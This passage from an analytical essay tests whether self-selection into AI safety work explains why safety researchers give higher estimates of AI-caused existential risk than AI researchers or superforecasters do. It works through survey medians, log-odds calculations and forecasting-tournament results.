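gap = ρσφ(α) / [*s*(1 − *s*)]

The next table gives the ρ that fits each pair of medians, assuming that 1% enter. It uses the spread observed in December 2024 for the earlier surveys too.

| AI researchers' median | Safety researchers' median | Gap in log-odds | σ needed if belief alone decides | ρ that fits if σ is 1.63 | ρ that fits if σ is 2.59 |
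|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (2022) | 30% (Bensinger, 2021) | 2.10 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 5% (2022) | 10% (parallel survey, 2021) | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 10% (2024) | 25% (safety leaders, 2026) | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

A ρ of 0.25 means that estimates account for about 6% of the variation in people's inclination to enter. That is believable if most people who could join decide mainly on pay, skills and where they want to live, though it seems low for a field whose purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. The fitted ρ stays between 0.20 and 0.35 if the share who enter is between 0.1% and 10%.

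Any gap between zero and 4.4 would have matched some positive value of ρ, so the model's match shows only that selection could have produced the gap.

### What would follow if selection explained everything

If selection explains the whole gap, the average estimate among everyone who could have entered the field is a weighted average of the two groups, with almost all the weight on those who stayed out. If 1% entered, including the safety researchers raises the average from 10% to 10.1%. If 10% entered, the average rises to 11%.

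This result doesn't depend on σ, ρ or the shape of the curve. So someone who blames the whole gap on selection has to conclude that the unselected estimate is about 10%, which is still high enough to make AI a top priority by the standard that Narayanan and Kapoor accept. She can't use selection into AI safety to argue for 1%, because AI researchers who never entered AI safety also give 10%. To argue for 1%, she would need to show that these researchers all share an error, or that selection affected them too.

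At the other extreme, suppose safety researchers started with the same estimates as everyone else and study alone raised them. An unselected group of researchers would then give about 25% after the same amount of study. If selection and study each account for half of the gap in log-odds, the group would give 16%. Its estimate therefore ranges from 10% to 25%, depending on how much of the gap between the two professions selection explains.

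### Testing the overlap

The averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but the individual answers help somewhat. If everyone above a certain level of worry entered safety research and everyone below it stayed out, every safety researcher would be more worried than every outsider.

The real groups overlap almost completely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out that AI researchers' answers in 2023 covered the whole scale from 0% to 100%. In December 2024, about 760 of 1,489 people (51%) gave at least 10%, and about 390 (26%) gave at least 25%. A few of them may work on safety, but most evidently do not, so many people who meet the running example's threshold work on something else.

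Low estimates are also common among safety researchers, at least in the 2021 surveys. Bensinger predicted that 80% of people at five organisations would put the risk above 10%. On the question closest to that prediction, only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did. One respondent gave about 2% on both of Bensinger's questions while putting the chance that humanity builds AGI at about 94%.

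A strict threshold at 10% is therefore wrong in both directions. But the safety leaders' answers suggest that a modified version may be close to the truth. The leaders' odds are three times those of the AI researchers at the median and the upper quartile, and 16 times as high at the lower quartile (14% against 1%). If ρ were 0.25 and everything followed normal curves, the whole distribution would shift by about the same amount. About seven of the 59 leaders should then have answered below 5%, but none did.

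Suppose instead that nobody with an estimate below 10% joins the safety field, and that a small fraction of everyone else joins for reasons unrelated to their estimates. The field's estimates would then resemble those of the upper half of AI researchers. Since 51% of AI researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, the median of this upper half is 25%, the same as the safety leaders' median.

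The safety leaders' mean of 34% also fits. All 1,489 answers average 18.2%, so the answers of 10% or more must average between 26% (if all the others were just under 10%) and 36% (if all the others were zero). A normal curve with a σ of 1.63 puts the quartiles of the upper half at 16%, 25% and 42%, compared with the leaders' 14%, 25% and 50%.

Some of this agreement must be luck, because the surveys used different questions and were fourteen months apart. The organisers also invited the leaders to a summit on existential risk, which filters them further, and the lower answers from 2021 don't fit a floor at 10%. Still, more of the data can be explained if a moderately high estimate is necessary for entry but far from sufficient than by either a strict threshold or a general tilt towards worry.

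It also fits what AI researchers say about their priorities. In December 2024, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, according to Portfolio, though presumably few meant to do it themselves. In a separate survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. A researcher can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still care more about disinformation or her own research.

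### Different questions and different invitations

Differences between the surveys may explain some of the gap, so we should consider them before crediting selection or learning. Bensinger's survey and the parallel one both covered safety researchers at about the same time, and both sent invitations to four of the same organisations. Yet their medians were 30% and 10%, a difference of 1.35 in log-odds, which is larger than the gap of 1.10 between AI researchers and safety leaders today.

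The parallel survey included deliberate misuse of AI and Bensinger's second question did not, so it should have produced higher estimates, but its estimates were lower. Differences in who responded explain part of this gap. Without the respondents from MIRI and those who gave no affiliation, Bensinger's median falls from 30% to 26%, which is still far above the parallel survey's 10%.

The wording of the survey questions may explain more of the gap. Bensinger asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. He counted losing 10% of humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, while some commenters took the phrase to mean losing most of it. Someone who reads it his way could expect an AI-caused loss that would not count under the AI researchers' question, which covered extinction and severe disempowerment. Respondents who think an AI failure would destroy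 nearly all of that potential give the same answer either way.

So two surveys of one field can differ by this much. To show that there is a gap of 1.10 to explain, researchers would have to give both groups the same questionnaire, with the same definition and deadline.

### Study, colleagues and careers

If the gap is real, the most serious alternative to selection is that studying AI risk makes people more worried about it. In 2023, AI researchers who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines gave a higher extinction risk than the rest, by 0.63 in log-odds. If thinking caused this difference, it could account for more than half of the present gap. Field also found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with safety concepts. But we would expect both results if worried people read more about the subject.

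Low answers may be missing among the safety leaders because people with estimates below 5% never entered the group, or because nobody who has studied the arguments for years still gives such an estimate. The parallel survey is evidence against the second explanation. Its organisers tried to restrict it to people who had taken the time to form their own views, but half of the respondents answered 10% or less.

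Unlike researchers, language models do not choose a career. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same question as the AI researchers. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. These estimates are not an independent check on human opinion, because language models learn from what people chose to write, and people who expect no catastrophe seldom write about one.

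If social influence drew colleagues towards a common view, estimates within the field should be closer together at both the high and low ends. But in the upper half of their answers, the safety leaders have an implied standard deviation of 1.63, the same as the AI researchers. Only the lower half is narrower, at 1.06 compared with 3.6. This looks more like missing sceptics than general conformity. With only 59 answers, each of the leaders' figures could easily be off by a quarter, so moderate pressure to agree remains possible.

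Social pressure can also push estimates down. In the discussion under Bensinger's survey, one researcher described feeling uneasy about giving 65% in an earlier survey, despite believing it was anonymous, because reputable colleagues would probably say 10%. After two conversations with people who seemed likely to be put off by high probabilities of transformative AI, the same researcher noticed having unintentionally given them unusually low probabilities that it would arrive within ten years. Bensinger suggested that a scientist seems sober when calling a risk small but worth attention, and seems like a crank when calling it large. If so, public estimates from the field are lower than private ones.

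Critics also argue that safety researchers have a reason to exaggerate the risk, because their jobs and standing depend on it being high. Defenders reply that someone who wanted money or fame would be unlikely to choose AI safety, and that AI developers have an equal motive to play the danger down. The critics' argument is too general, since the same could be said of specialists in nuclear war or climate change.

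If a stake in the industry lowered estimates, researchers at companies should be less worried than those at universities, but in 2023 both groups gave the same median estimate of extinction risk. This comparison doesn't rule out an incentive among safety researchers, and it is weak evidence about the leading companies, whose staff AI Impacts probably under-represents because they publish less at the venues it samples from.

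### When the two sides argued

If sceptics doubt the risk only because they haven't heard the arguments, they should become more worried after hearing them from people who believe them. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had months to exchange arguments, but few changed their minds. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

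The two groups answered the same question here, and their medians differ by 2.1 in log-odds, nearly twice the gap between AI researchers and safety leaders. Selection into safety work can't explain much of this difference unless many of the AI experts were safety researchers, which observers of the tournament dispute.

In 2023, the institute ran a smaller follow-up project with 11 worried participants, all specialists, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They discussed the arguments at length and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One participant thought the discussion was more constructive than in the tournament, though arguably still not constructive enough. Neither group moved substantially towards the other, and learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point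 of the 20-point gap between the two groups.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the learning explanation, in which exposure alone makes people worried. It is weaker evidence against the idea that years of study make people worried, because two months is a short time and these sceptics knew the main arguments beforehand.

The size of the gap between the two sides is weak evidence about any profession, because the institute recruited people for their opposing views. Among the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Splitting these experts at their median would create groups with medians of 0.25% and 12%, a gap of 4.0 in log-odds. Comparing the most worried third with the least worried third would widen the gap to about 5.8. The project's gap of 5.3 lies between these two figures, so recruiting by opinion from a single profession could have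 produced it.

The participants agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. That question covered more outcomes and a longer period, but the similar answers suggest that much of the dispute is about how soon and how completely things might go wrong. If the groups differed only in general pessimism, they would have disagreed about both questions.

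### Sceptics are selected too

If worried people leave other professions to work on AI safety, the people who remain are also a selected group. A forecaster who came to believe that AI would probably kill everyone might stop forecasting elections and join a safety organisation. A student with the same belief might refuse to go into machine learning. Defenders of the AI safety field often make this point when a critic contrasts its members with supposedly neutral outsiders.

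Departures to AI safety on any likely scale can't explain why superforecasters are so much less worried than AI experts. Even if a tenth of all superforecasters had left, all of them more worried than everyone who stayed, putting them back would raise the median only from 0.38% to about 0.46%, given the spread observed in the tournament. If a third had left under the same assumption, the median of the full group would be the upper quartile of those who remain, which is 1%.

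The same calculation gives a larger effect for AI researchers. If worry had kept a tenth of potential researchers out of the field, the median of the full group would be about 12% instead of 10%. If it had kept out a third, the median would be 25%, the same as the safety leaders'. A third is hard to believe, but the AI researchers' median is reliable only if few people avoided machine learning out of fear.

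Selection into forecasting could matter more than selection out of it. People become superforecasters by doing well on questions settled within a year or so, where the safe answer is often that nothing dramatic will happen. Someone who habitually distrusts predictions of upheaval will do well on such questions, whether or not that habit suits a new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the opposite bias, that forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Neither effect can be quantified without estimates from before people took up forecasting.

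However, a general distrust of dramatic claims can't fully explain why superforecasters differ from experts on extinction. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups estimated in May and June 2026 the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters thought serious harm at least as likely as experts did, so whatever sets them apart on extinction seems specific to extinction.
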